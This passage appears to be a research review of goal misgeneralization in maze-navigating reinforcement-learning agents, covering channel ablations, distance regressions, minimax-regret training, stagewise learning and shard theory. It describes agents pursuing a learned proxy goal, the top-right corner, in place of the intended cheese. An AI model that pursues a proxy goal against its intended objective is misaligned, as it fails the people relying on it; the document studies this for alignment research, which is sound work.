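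The author warns that the contrast is probably exaggerated. When the cheese is in the training region, the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. The table also leaves out mazes in which the channel's total was low, so it doesn't show how often these channels matter. The 33% and 34.7% are not estimates of how often the agent gets the cheese.

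The mouse doesn't always follow channel 121. When the channel's value is high and cheese outside the training region is in the upward direction, the mouse goes up about 89% of the time, compared with 99% when the corner is up. Other parts of the network must sometimes outweigh the channel, mostly by sending the mouse towards the corner. This difference may be specific to channel 121, since channel 73 doesn't show it.

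### Switching off channel 121

To find out whether channel 121 causes the upward moves, the author set it to zero in the 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 with cheese at the bottom right. The agent rarely needs to go up to reach cheese there, so a false "up" signal should do more harm than good. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before.

The silenced agent succeeded where the original failed in 15.7% of the mazes, and the reverse happened in 3.5%. Some of these differences come from chance, but chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, and gains were more than four times as common. The published percentages add up to 98%, and the missing 2% is too small to change the result.

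The test shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse up. It doesn't show that the channel pushes it towards the corner in particular, because any edit that made the mouse less inclined to go up would help it find cheese at the bottom. A useful second test would put the cheese at the top left. If the channel also encodes the way to the cheese, silencing it should make the mouse less successful there.

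Channel 121 also explains only part of the pull towards the corner, since the agent still misses the cheese in nearly half the mazes when that channel is silenced. The author listed ten channels that seem to represent directions, some for two at once, such as "down or left", but checked only channels 121 and 73 in random mazes. Setting 16 important channels to zero in one maze changed many of the arrows, yet the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The author admits this is a poor test because some channels are never near zero in normal use. One ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never normally receive.

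### The larger sum wins

The author hypothesizes that many of the network's components each push for a particular move. Some respond to the path to the cheese, some to the path to the corner, and some to either one depending on the maze. The last layers add up the pushes. If the total for the move towards the cheese is larger, the mouse goes to the cheese, and otherwise it goes to the corner.

A larger total makes a move more probable but doesn't guarantee it. If the cheese move's total exceeds the corner move's by *d*, the cheese move is e^*d* times as probable as the corner move. The cheese move's median probability is normally 0.81, so *d* is ln(0.81/0.19), or about 1.5, if the corner move gets all the remaining probability. Subtracting the cheese vector lowers the median to 0.03, which makes *d* about −3.5 under the same assumption. On this rough calculation, the corner move's total would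 be 3.5 higher than the cheese move's in a typical choice if the network couldn't detect the cheese, and detecting it raises *d* by about 5.

Part of the hypothesis follows from the network's design, because any network of this kind ends with a weighted sum. The more informative part is that some terms in this sum can be clearly interpreted as moves, and that they can switch from heading for the cheese to heading for the corner. The hypothesis doesn't explain why they switch, which the author leaves as the main open question.

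A simple experiment, which no one has reported trying, could link the findings about the two halves of the network. If the top-right vector works through these channels, adding it at the halfway layer should raise the totals of channels 121 and 73 on the way to the corner.

The author offers a "wild guess" about the cause. The mouse may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese only later, and training may have ended once it got the cheese every time, before the old goal had disappeared.

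Later work on different agents makes this guess more plausible. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach one coloured shape, then trained copies of them to reach another. When they tested 96 of these agents on pairs of objects, the agents still valued the colour and shape of their first target, even if the second target had neither. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

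Something similar could have happened in the maze. Heading for the top right led to reward throughout the 5×5 agent's training, so an early habit of going there could have weakened what the network learned about distant cheese. But Brown and Young chose the order of the two goals, and they studied colours and shapes rather than locations. It is still a guess that the 5×5 agent learned to head for the corner first, but running copies of the network saved early in training would show whether it did.

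### A place or a direction?

Trim and Grayston tested whether one of Langosco's maze networks heads for the corner itself or just moves up and right. In a maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with more than 80% probability, which fits either explanation. They then drew a maze in which it could go up or take a step left that brought it closer to "the goal", apparently the top-right corner. It went left with 96% probability. A simple habit of going up and right can't explain that choice, but one hand-made maze isn't enough to establish a general rule.

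Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output. In one maze, the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right edge. The map lit up near the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it, towards the top right. To test whether the corner was a step towards the cheese, they put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%, so they found no support for the idea.

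A bright area around the cheese on the saliency map shows that the cheese affects the network's output, but the cheese could make the move towards the corner only slightly less probable, without changing the agent's choice. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier research which found that saliency maps alone can't explain an agent's behaviour, and that researchers need to change the environment and see what happens.

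None of this explains how the network finds a path around the walls. Trim and Grayston saw hints in an early layer of something like a flood fill, in which information spreads outward from the mouse along the corridors, but they call the evidence fuzzy. According to *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent*, another agent trained by reinforcement learning plans with a bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a route at once.

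### Agents with other targets

Looking inside an agent can also change how we interpret its preferences. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, and it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined agents that seemed to care about shape in this kind of test. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line, where shape can't matter, predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The network receives the picture as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that happens to detect its target through the green values will therefore favour the gem, whatever its shape. The paper concludes that the apparent preference for shape came from which colour channel the agent happened to rely on after training.

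The study of Heist, the Procgen game with keys and a gem, examined how an agent with several targets chooses between them. In training, locks forced the agent to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. In a test maze without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it still collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Like the pull towards the corner, this habit persisted where it was no longer useful.

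The Heist network appears to use a different mechanism from the maze network. Its activations are strongly negative in regions the agent has yet to visit. When the agent collects a key, the activations around that key jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. When the researchers set the activations in chosen regions to zero without changing the maze, the agent avoided those regions in every test, whichever key or gem was there. The signal therefore concerns places rather than particular objects. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect.

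The Heist researchers also trained simple classifiers to read information from each layer. Classifiers on the middle convolutional layers identified the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy. Those predicting the next direction did much worse, reaching at most 67%, in a fully connected layer near the end. This roughly matches the order in the maze network, where the halfway layer carries the position of the cheese and channels for "up" and "right" appear later.

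The resemblance is limited because the Heist network has only five convolutional layers and most of the results come from one saved copy. The Heist network's later layers use the same channels for all the targets, so searching them for a counterpart to channel 55 would probably fail. The maze network's direction channels may be a better comparison, since they are also used for more than one destination.

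## How the training mazes shift the balance between corner and cheese

Test reward rose with the size of the training region in Langosco and colleagues' series of maze networks, but reward alone doesn't show what determines where a mouse goes. Mini and colleagues therefore checked whether the three distances that predict the 5×5 agent's choices also predict the other networks' choices.

### Three distances, thirteen networks

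They fitted the three-distance model separately to each network from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes per network:

| Agent | Cheese to corner, straight line | Decision square to cheese, steps | Decision square to cheese, straight line |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 3×3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4×4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5×5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6×6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
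| 7×7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8×8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9×9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10×10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11×11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12×12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13×13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14×14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15×15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The team left out the 1×1 and 2×2 agents because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. If the sample excluded mazes with cheese inside that block, as their paper describes, every run by these two agents would have been a miss, and a regression needs both hits and misses to estimate what separates them.

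The cheese's distance from the corner has a strongly negative coefficient in all thirteen networks, and it is the largest of the three in magnitude in every network except the 6×6. The number of steps to the cheese also has a negative coefficient in every network. The straight-line distance to the cheese is a much weaker predictor, with a coefficient that is exactly zero in three networks, slightly positive in one and close to zero in three more.

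The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, so the L1 penalty may keep one and drop the other even if both matter a little. Still, the zero coefficients are a second reason to doubt that visual closeness to the cheese has an effect of its own. The first was the repeat sample, in which visual distance added nothing for the 5×5 agent. Mini and colleagues describe their findings as "mostly consistent" across the networks, which is fair for the other two distances.

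A sample of 550 mazes is enough to establish the sign of a large effect but not its size. When the team fitted the model to 5,239 runs of the 5×5 agent, the coefficients for steps and straight-line distance to the cheese were −0.577 and −0.516. In the smaller sample, the same network's coefficients are −0.348 and −0.745, so straight-line distance has the stronger effect instead of steps. With about a tenth of the data, the margins of error are roughly three times as wide, so differences of a few tenths between networks mean little.

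The table shows no tendency for the cheese's distance from the corner to matter less to agents that trained with a larger region, and the 15×15 agent's coefficient is larger than the 5×5 agent's. But the coefficient only measures how fast the odds of reaching the cheese fall with distance. How often the mouse gets the cheese overall also depends on the intercept, which the team doesn't report for these networks.

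The 15×15 agent has a steeper coefficient than the 5×5 agent, but moving the cheese away from the corner could still reduce its chance of reaching the cheese far less. If its intercept were 4, moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner would lower that chance from 98% to 91%. For the 5×5 agent, whose intercept is 1.355 in the large sample, the same change lowers the chance from 80% to 49%.

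The sample may also inflate the larger agents' coefficients. The paper describes excluding cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares for every network, so most of the 15×15 agent's test mazes still had cheese inside its training region. For that agent, cheese farther from the corner is also more likely to be in an unfamiliar position. Each network's success rate at decision squares would show the shift in balance more directly, but Mini and colleagues give one only for the 5×5 agent.

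### A few mazes with the cheese far away

Enlarging the region moves the cheese a little in nearly every training maze. Researchers can instead leave the cheese in the corner in all but a small share of mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies that share and compares ordinary training with methods that search for the unusual mazes and train on them repeatedly.

Its main test is a game called "cheese in the corner", which differs from the Procgen maze in several ways:

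- Every maze has 13×13 squares, and the special corner is at the top left.
- Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so there can be loops and several equally short routes. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of mazes with cheese in the corner.
- The mouse starts on a random open square instead of in the opposite corner.
- The network receives three grids marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and doesn't have to extract them from a picture.

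The network is again based on IMPALA and trains with PPO for 200 million moves. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the discount factor is 0.999.

The researchers call a maze "distinguishing" if a mouse could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended objective. A maze with cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because any shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese. Most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The researchers set the share of distinguishing mazes in training, called alpha, to values from 0.001% to 10%, as well as to 0 and 100%.

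With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner in test mazes until alpha reached about 10%. The researchers also counted how often it reached the corner, which Langosco and colleagues did not report for their sweep. Agents that rarely reached the cheese often reached the corner, so they had a misplaced goal and weren't simply lost.

The threshold depends on the game. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, ordinary training succeeded with alpha at 1%. In CoinRun, 2% greatly reduced the problem, but that was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried.

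### What a regret-seeking algorithm does

A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. In this game, the best return is 0.999^(d−1), where d is the number of moves on the shortest path to the cheese.

Take two mazes. In maze A the cheese is in the corner, ten moves away. In maze B it is five moves away, off the route to the corner. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets these results:

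| | Maze A | Maze B |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Best possible return | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Return of the corner-seeking mouse | 0.991 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.996 |

If 99% of training mazes are like A and 1% are like B, the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.981 and a perfect mouse 0.991, a difference of about 0.01. Training is never perfect, and if it ends within 0.01 of the best possible average, it could produce either mouse.

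The study's first theorem generalizes this example. If the share of revealing mazes is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy can pursue the proxy in every maze and still count as good enough. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether a network learns it depends on the network's inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover.

Suppose an algorithm always picks the training mazes with the highest regret. It then picks maze B every time. The corner-seeking mouse's average drops from 0.981 to 0, so training pushes strongly against heading for the corner. Once the mouse gets the cheese in B, the regret there disappears. If the mouse then got worse at maze A, A would have the higher regret and the algorithm would return to it.

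The second theorem covers the ideal version of this process, minimax regret, which minimizes the highest regret that any choice of mazes could produce. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle play perfectly in every maze, so the lowest achievable value is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of zero, the policy's average regret is at most 0.01 in any mixture of mazes, including the test mazes. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.996 in maze B, so it can't meet this standard.

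Selecting mazes by regret avoids those in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese, because the best possible return in such a maze is zero, which leaves no regret. When the researchers instead selected mazes where the mouse scored badly, these impossible mazes typically made up about 80% of the algorithm's collection, and the agents failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

### How rare the revealing mazes can be

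Two practical methods approximate the ideal. The simpler, prioritized level replay, draws random mazes, estimates the regret in each and keeps up to 4,096 with high regret. The network trains only on these mazes. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of mazes it has just used, by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of revealing mazes it had found but couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one.

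Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The researchers tried calculating it exactly from the shortest path, which works only in games simple enough to solve. They also tried a cruder estimate, the best return the agent has achieved in that maze.

In the "cheese in the corner" environment, every version of the two methods worked when 1% of the training mazes were revealing (alpha = 1%), while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret worked at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million mazes in an ordinary training run (6,100 rounds of 256) would be revealing. The other versions each failed when the share was too low, and replay with the cruder estimate was the weakest.

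When alpha is zero, there are no revealing mazes to find. ACCEL still succeeded when its edits could move the cheese anywhere, but those edits create the revealing mazes that were missing from training.

The cruder estimate failed more badly in a version of the keys-and-chests game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. If an agent has never done well in a maze, its best past return is low, so the maze appears to have little regret even though a better agent would score highly. In that game, an agent is unlikely to do well in a revealing maze by luck, so the algorithm missed those mazes.

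The researchers tested one agent from each training method in a single maze, moving the cheese to each of 122 squares. Some agents that usually got the cheese still failed when it was on particular squares.

Longer ordinary training is a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, with alpha at 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million moves. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion moves of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took roughly 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary runs on the same processor.

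### Would this fix the 5×5 agent?

Nobody reports having tried these methods on the Procgen maze. The 5×5 agent seems at first to contradict the idea that more revealing mazes help. Its cheese is usually outside the corner square, so alpha is already very high, yet the agent still often heads for the corner in test mazes.

The puzzle comes from choosing the wrong proxy. A mouse that heads for the top-right region and then goes to any cheese it finds there would get the cheese in every one of the 5×5 agent's training mazes. None of those mazes is therefore revealing for this proxy, and alpha is effectively zero. An algorithm limited to the same mazes would find almost no regret, so it would need to be able to put the cheese outside the region.

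One of the study's appendices comes close to testing this. The researchers kept the cheese in the corner in most mazes and moved it only within a small region in the others, then repeated the experiment with larger regions. The regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere. This is encouraging, but even a small region is more informative in these mazes, where the mouse starts on a random square, than in Procgen, where it always approaches from the bottom left.

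Ordinary training did badly with every region size in that appendix, including the whole maze. The revealing mazes must therefore have been too rare for it at every size, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that Langosco and colleagues got from larger regions.

An earlier attempt kept the training mazes the same and changed the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained Procgen maze agents for two-thirds of a 75-million-move run and then paused. They gave sample runs to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which identified in 80% of queries that cheese and location were confounded. They then ran each agent, without training it further, in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of runs. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which replaced the usual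 reward for the rest of training in the original mazes.

In the experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest, test reward rose for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, most for size 4, but not for size 1. Nait El Barj and Sautory don't report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so some of the gains could be chance. GPT-4 Turbo was right 77% of the time about whether a route reached the cheese, though it solved only 10% of mazes itself.

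### First the corner, then the cheese

The ARENA project guessed that the 5×5 agent first learned to go to the corner and only later learned to go to the cheese. No one has published the 5×5 agent's behaviour from early in training, but Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed similar agents throughout training in a much simpler game.

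The researchers removed the inner walls from the "cheese in the corner" maze task, leaving an open room of 11×11 squares where the mouse can start anywhere. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the exact regret at any point in training instead of estimating it from sample runs. They put the cheese on a random square in 40% to 70% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

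In a typical run, the agent's behaviour went through distinct stages with fairly abrupt changes between them:

1. The mouse moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever it and the cheese are.
2. It takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if there is one.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

In the second stage, the mouse's behavior resembles a mixture of the two goals. The mouse gets cheese that is on the way to the corner but ignores cheese that lies in another direction. Stopping training there would have produced a competent agent with a misgeneralized goal.

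Agents can skip the second stage, in which they head for the corner. When the cheese was on a random square in 60% or 70% of episodes and the discount factor was 0.99, they went straight from drifting up and left to seeking the cheese. With 70% and a discount factor of 0.98, only some runs skipped the corner stage. The Procgen agents were trained with a discount factor of 0.999, outside the tested range of 0.97 to 0.99, and had walls to get around, so we can't tell from these results which stages they went through.

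### Why a simpler policy can last

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the network's parameters can vary more without much effect on performance. Across 25 agents, the average estimated coefficient rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each change of stage.

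Their theory describes an idealized learner that updates its beliefs about which parameters are best after each episode. After *n* episodes, it prefers a simple policy to a more complex one with lower regret as long as

n / ln n < (λ_complex − λ_simple) / (regret_simple − regret_complex)

If the better policy's λ is 100 higher and its regret is 0.1 lower, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the learner switches after about 9,100 episodes. The learner keeps the simple policy for longer when the difference in regret is smaller. With a difference of only 0.05, it switches after about 19,800 episodes.

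If the extra regret is zero, the switch never happens. The extra regret is close to zero for the 5×5 agent, because it already gets the cheese in practically every training maze. A policy that sought cheese everywhere would do hardly any better there. On this theory, longer training in the same mazes wouldn't remove the pull towards the corner unless a pure cheese-seeking policy happened to be simpler. Estimating λ for the 5×5 agent and for an agent trained with cheese anywhere would be a useful test of the theory.

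The theory hasn't been proved for real networks, which learn by small adjustments to a single set of parameters. Elliott and colleagues use it to make predictions, and the results from their agents support the main one, that complexity rises when regret suddenly falls.

### What remains of an earlier goal

In the open room, the final policy shows no trace of the corner stage, because the training episodes penalize any remaining preference for the corner. Brown and Young used coloured shapes instead of corners as targets, and their agents' later training didn't penalize the old goal.

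The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one target and 96 with a second target after the first. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. They then gave every object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that a larger gap in scores meant a more reliable preference.

Scores were fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs of objects. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, many of which they had never seen in training. Because the scores come from the agent's own choices in other pairs, this figure doesn't measure how well training history predicts preferences.

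For that, Brown and Young built a separate model, which gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training changes it. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a target raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level, and leaves other features alone. (The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.)

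Suppose all values start at zero and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. If the next target is a red diamond, red already supplies 1 of the required 2. The missing 1 is split evenly, so red ends at 1.5 and diamond at 0.5, while cross stays at 1. In an agent trained only on the red diamond, diamond would reach 1. The model reproduces both main effects in the real agents: cross keeps its value, and diamond gains less because both targets are red.

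A version of the model that used only the last target predicted preferences less well, which supports the idea that early goals persist. But a version that left out the order of the targets did almost as well as the full model. The targets an agent trained on mattered much more than their order, although order had clear effects when the two targets shared a feature. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so differences between individual agents could partly be due to chance.

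## What the mixed behaviour says about competing goals

The 5×5 agent crosses some mazes to reach distant cheese and walks past nearby cheese in others. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals, and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. But there are at least four ways to read this behaviour:

- The agent has one goal, the top-right corner, and it is the wrong one.
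- It has two goals of fixed value, the cheese and the corner, and heads for whichever is worth more after discounting for distance.
- It has several goals, or shards, whose strength depends on the situation.
- It has no goals, only local rules that turn features of the mouse's surroundings into moves.

These readings disagree about what should happen when researchers change a maze:

| Reading | Longer corridor to the cheese | Cheese farther from the corner, same number of steps from the mouse | Cheese closer in a straight line, same number of steps |
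| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Two fixed goals, discounted | Cheese slightly less likely | No effect, or cheese slightly more likely | No effect |
| Goals that depend on the situation | Cheese less likely | Cheese less likely | Cheese more likely |
| Local rules | No effect unless the walls near the mouse change | No effect | Cheese more likely if it comes into range |
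| *Observed in the 5×5 agent* | Cheese less likely | Cheese less likely | Weak and inconsistent evidence |

### One wrong goal

Reaching the corner describes the 1×1 agent's goal well. It can't be the 5×5 agent's only goal, because that agent turns towards the cheese and reaches it in about 71% of the test mazes with a decision square.

Turner argues that the corner couldn't have been the 5×5 agent's whole goal, even in training. An agent whose only goal was to reach the top-right region would get there and still have to find the cheese among 13 to 17 open squares. Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, some of which wouldn't maximize reward on their own. This differs from a common explanation of goal misgeneralization, which is that several goals would have earned full reward in training and the network learned one of the wrong ones. That explanation does work for the 1×1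 agent.

The first half of this argument seems right. As *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows, pursuing a proxy can be nearly optimal if training rarely separates it from the real goal, but the 5×5 agent's cheese is usually off the corner square. The second half doesn't follow, because "go to the top-right region, then to the cheese" would earn full reward in training and could be called a single goal with two stages. The evidence against that goal comes from test mazes such as seed 95,942, where the arrows lead to cheese in the bottom-right corner. A mouse that went to the top right first would normally miss that cheese.

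Turner argues that the mixed behaviour is evidence against a view Turner attributes to other people, that training selects whichever policies earn the most reward and inductive biases only break ties. If that view were right, Turner says, the 5×5 setting would produce agents that always go to the cheese. One reader doubted that anyone holds this view, pointing out that it implies training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its training data, and that nobody predicts this.

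The reader's reply is fair, and Turner's inference has another problem. The 5×5 agent gets the cheese in almost every training maze, so it earns nearly as much training reward as a pure cheese-seeker would. Its behaviour in test mazes is what we'd expect if inductive biases had determined which of the two agents training produced. The mixed behaviour therefore doesn't refute even the crude view that Turner describes.

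### Two goals and a discount

An agent with two fixed goals would compare their values after discounting each for distance. With the training discount factor of 0.999, a target 20 steps away keeps 0.999^20, or 98%, of its value. A target 40 steps away keeps 96%, so doubling the distance reduces the value by only about two percentage points.

Suppose that the cheese is worth C, the corner is worth K, and the mouse expects to get only the one it chooses. It should go for the cheese when

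C × 0.999^(steps to cheese) > K × 0.999^(steps to corner)

Taking logarithms turns this into a simple cutoff:

steps to cheese − steps to corner < 1,000 × ln(C / K), approximately

If the cheese is worth 5% more than the corner, the mouse should choose the cheese unless it is at least 49 steps farther away. If the cheese is worth 10% more, the cutoff is 95 steps. Distance can therefore change the decision in an ordinary maze only if the two values are within a few percent of each other.

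The number of steps to a target seems to affect the policy much more than the training discount factor would predict. Lengthening a corridor made the policy far less likely to pursue the cheese. The policy could still have two fixed goals, because it may behave as if it had a different discount factor from the one used in training. With a factor of 0.95, a target 20 steps away would keep only 36% of its value.

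No discount factor can produce an effect of straight-line distance, though, because the delay before the reward depends only on the number of steps. Grietzer therefore sees the straight-line effects as evidence against simple utility functions, which give each outcome a fixed value.

The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese matters is weak, because the effect held in one sample of mazes but not in the next. Grietzer calls the statistics non-rigorous and holds off on strong conclusions until someone understands the network's mechanism better.

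There is better evidence against two fixed goals. If the mouse had two fixed goals, then for a given number of steps to the cheese, the cheese should be more attractive when the decision square is farther from the corner. When the cheese is far from the corner, the decision square usually is too, so the mouse should choose the cheese slightly more often. Instead it chooses the cheese much less often, and this is the best-supported effect in the regressions.

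Fixed values also have trouble explaining the mouse's behaviour in some individual mazes. In seed 59,195, the mouse is three squares above the cheese and still leaves for the far corner. Unless walls make the route to the cheese much longer than it looks, a mouse with fixed values would do this only if it valued the corner so much that it chose the corner in nearly every maze. The 5×5 agent usually chooses the cheese. One hand-picked maze can't settle the matter, but the cutoff formula makes the fixed-values reading easy to test on the existing runs. If that reading is right, the same difference in steps should separate cheese from corner in every maze, apart from some random variation.

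### A stranger utility function

A less simple utility function might do better. Grietzer proposes one that could explain both of the well-supported effects:

- On every turn, the agent receives value that is higher the closer it is to the top right.
- Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant amount.
- The agent doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.
- It discounts later value.

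The third condition matters because the corner gives a reward on every turn. An agent that knew that reaching the cheese would end the game would lose all its future rewards by going there, so it might well avoid the cheese.

In a simple version with no discounting, the mouse loses one point per turn for every square of straight-line distance between it and the corner, and gains 50 points for reaching the cheese. A detour of three steps each way adds six turns. If the cheese is about 4 squares from the corner, the mouse loses about 24 points on the detour and should take it. If the cheese is about 19 squares away, the mouse would lose about 114 points and should skip it. With a corridor of ten steps each way, the mouse would lose about 80 points even when the cheese is near the corner, so it should skip that cheese too.

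One fixed utility function can make the mouse prefer cheese that is near the corner and a short walk away. It can't explain an effect of straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, but that effect has the weakest support. Grietzer is "somewhat skeptical" that such functions would match the data in a detailed comparison but thinks they deserve fair consideration. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, which would need little more than the runs the team already has.

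### Goals that depend on the situation

Turner set up the maze project to study ideas from shard theory, in which a shard is a learned influence on decisions that grows stronger in situations like those in which training rewarded it. When a reader of Mini and colleagues' first write-up couldn't see how the results related to the theory, Turner listed several of its claims. Agents have multiple goals, and the situation determines which are active. An agent's reward history helps predict which goals will be active in a new situation. Each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately, as they did with channels 55 and 42.

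The theory traces the mouse's behaviour to the moves that training reinforced. In training, moves towards the cheese usually differed from moves towards the corner only near the end of a trip, when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the top right. Grietzer suggests that each kind of closeness therefore came to strengthen the pull of the cheese, so that in a new maze the pull grows as the cheese gets closer to the mouse or to the top right. Training didn't distinguish between closeness in steps and closeness in a straight line, so the network may respond to both.

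Cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less because the mouse was never rewarded for going to cheese there. If the mouse had two fixed goals, we would expect the opposite effect.

The explanation is also flexible, which makes it harder to test. If only the number of steps had mattered, or only straight-line distance, a supporter could have said that the network had settled on one meaning of "close". One prediction is easier to test: the 15×15 agent often found cheese far from the corner in training, so the cheese's distance from the corner should matter less to it than to the 5×5 agent. The published coefficients show no such trend, although they come from small samples and may be distorted by maze selection.

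In a separate argument about whether trained agents seek power, a critic told Turner that words like "motivations" were too vague to show whether shard theory conflicts with other views. For example, shards might be small agents with their own utility functions, each active in certain situations. Turner agreed that the theory needs more precision and gave that as a reason for starting the maze project.

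*Exploring shard like behavior* (2024) tests the hypothesis that the cheese significantly affects the policy's decisions only within an area of influence around it. The study looks for this area using empty mazes, deliberately placed cheese and probes of the network's layers. A fixed-size area would be hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the 5×5 agent, which made a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but did not make a two-square detour in another. If there is an area of influence, it probably shrinks as the cheese gets farther from the corner.

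Stable preferences wouldn't contradict the shard reading either. Brown and Young found roughly coherent preferences in their maze agents, but they measured each preference over 100 episodes in different mazes. An agent could prefer red crosses to blue rings on average and still choose the ring whenever the layout favours it.

### What people expected

Before publishing any results, Turner's team described the 5×5 agent's training and asked readers to predict its behaviour. One question asked them to divide 100% between three descriptions of the agent's goals. These are the answers of four people who gave numbers:

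| Forecaster | A single objective that the network plans over | Several goals, activated by context | Something stranger than either |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |

A fifth person gave an 80% probability to a single goal. This answer may have been written later than the others, since it mentions recent work on the network that plays Heist. Hardly any of the others expected a single goal, so the evidence against one didn't overturn a common belief among these readers.

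The written predictions were often close to what happened. Forecaster A expected the mouse to generally head right and to go to cheese within about five squares, but far less often to cheese beyond that. Forecaster B expected success to decline as the cheese got farther from the training region. Another reader expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese in very small mazes and to visit the top right first in very large ones.

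Forecaster C also estimated the probability that each of three statistics would make the cheese more attractive to the mouse: 90% for a shorter straight line from the cheese to the corner, 73% for fewer steps from the decision square to the cheese, and 70% for a shorter straight line from the decision square to the cheese. The evidence the team later found was strongest for the first and weakest for the last. But C underestimated how often the mouse would get distant cheese, and would have been surprised if it got more than 30% of the cheese in the two quadrants farthest from the training region's side of the maze.

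Before seeing how the agent behaved, Turner also predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region, look for cheese once there, and sometimes pursue cheese elsewhere. Turner counts this in favour of shard theory. It counts against the idea that training picks at random from all the goals that would have earned full reward, because most of those goals involve neither the cheese nor the corner in a test maze. It's weaker evidence against other ways of thinking about the problem, since Forecaster A reached a similar prediction by asking what a convolutional network would find easiest to learn, and Forecaster D by considering which directions the mouse rarely had to move in during training.

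There were only a handful of volunteers, and A had already talked to the team about its results. There was also no agreed way to decide between "several goals" and "something stranger". When the team asked whether it would conclude that the policy combined a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part, D answered "conclude what you want" and declined to give a number.

### Why one square isn't enough

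An agent is dynamically inconsistent if its priorities change as it carries out a plan, even though it has learned nothing new. A mouse might turn towards the cheese at the decision square, then favour the corner two squares later and turn back. It would favour the cheese again at the decision square and, with no memory of the first attempt, could go back and forth for a long time.

Grietzer weakly suspects that the 5×5 agent is systematically inconsistent in this way. If the pull of the cheese depends on its visual distance from the mouse, the pull changes with every move. Following a winding corridor can increase that distance while reducing the number of steps left to reach the cheese.

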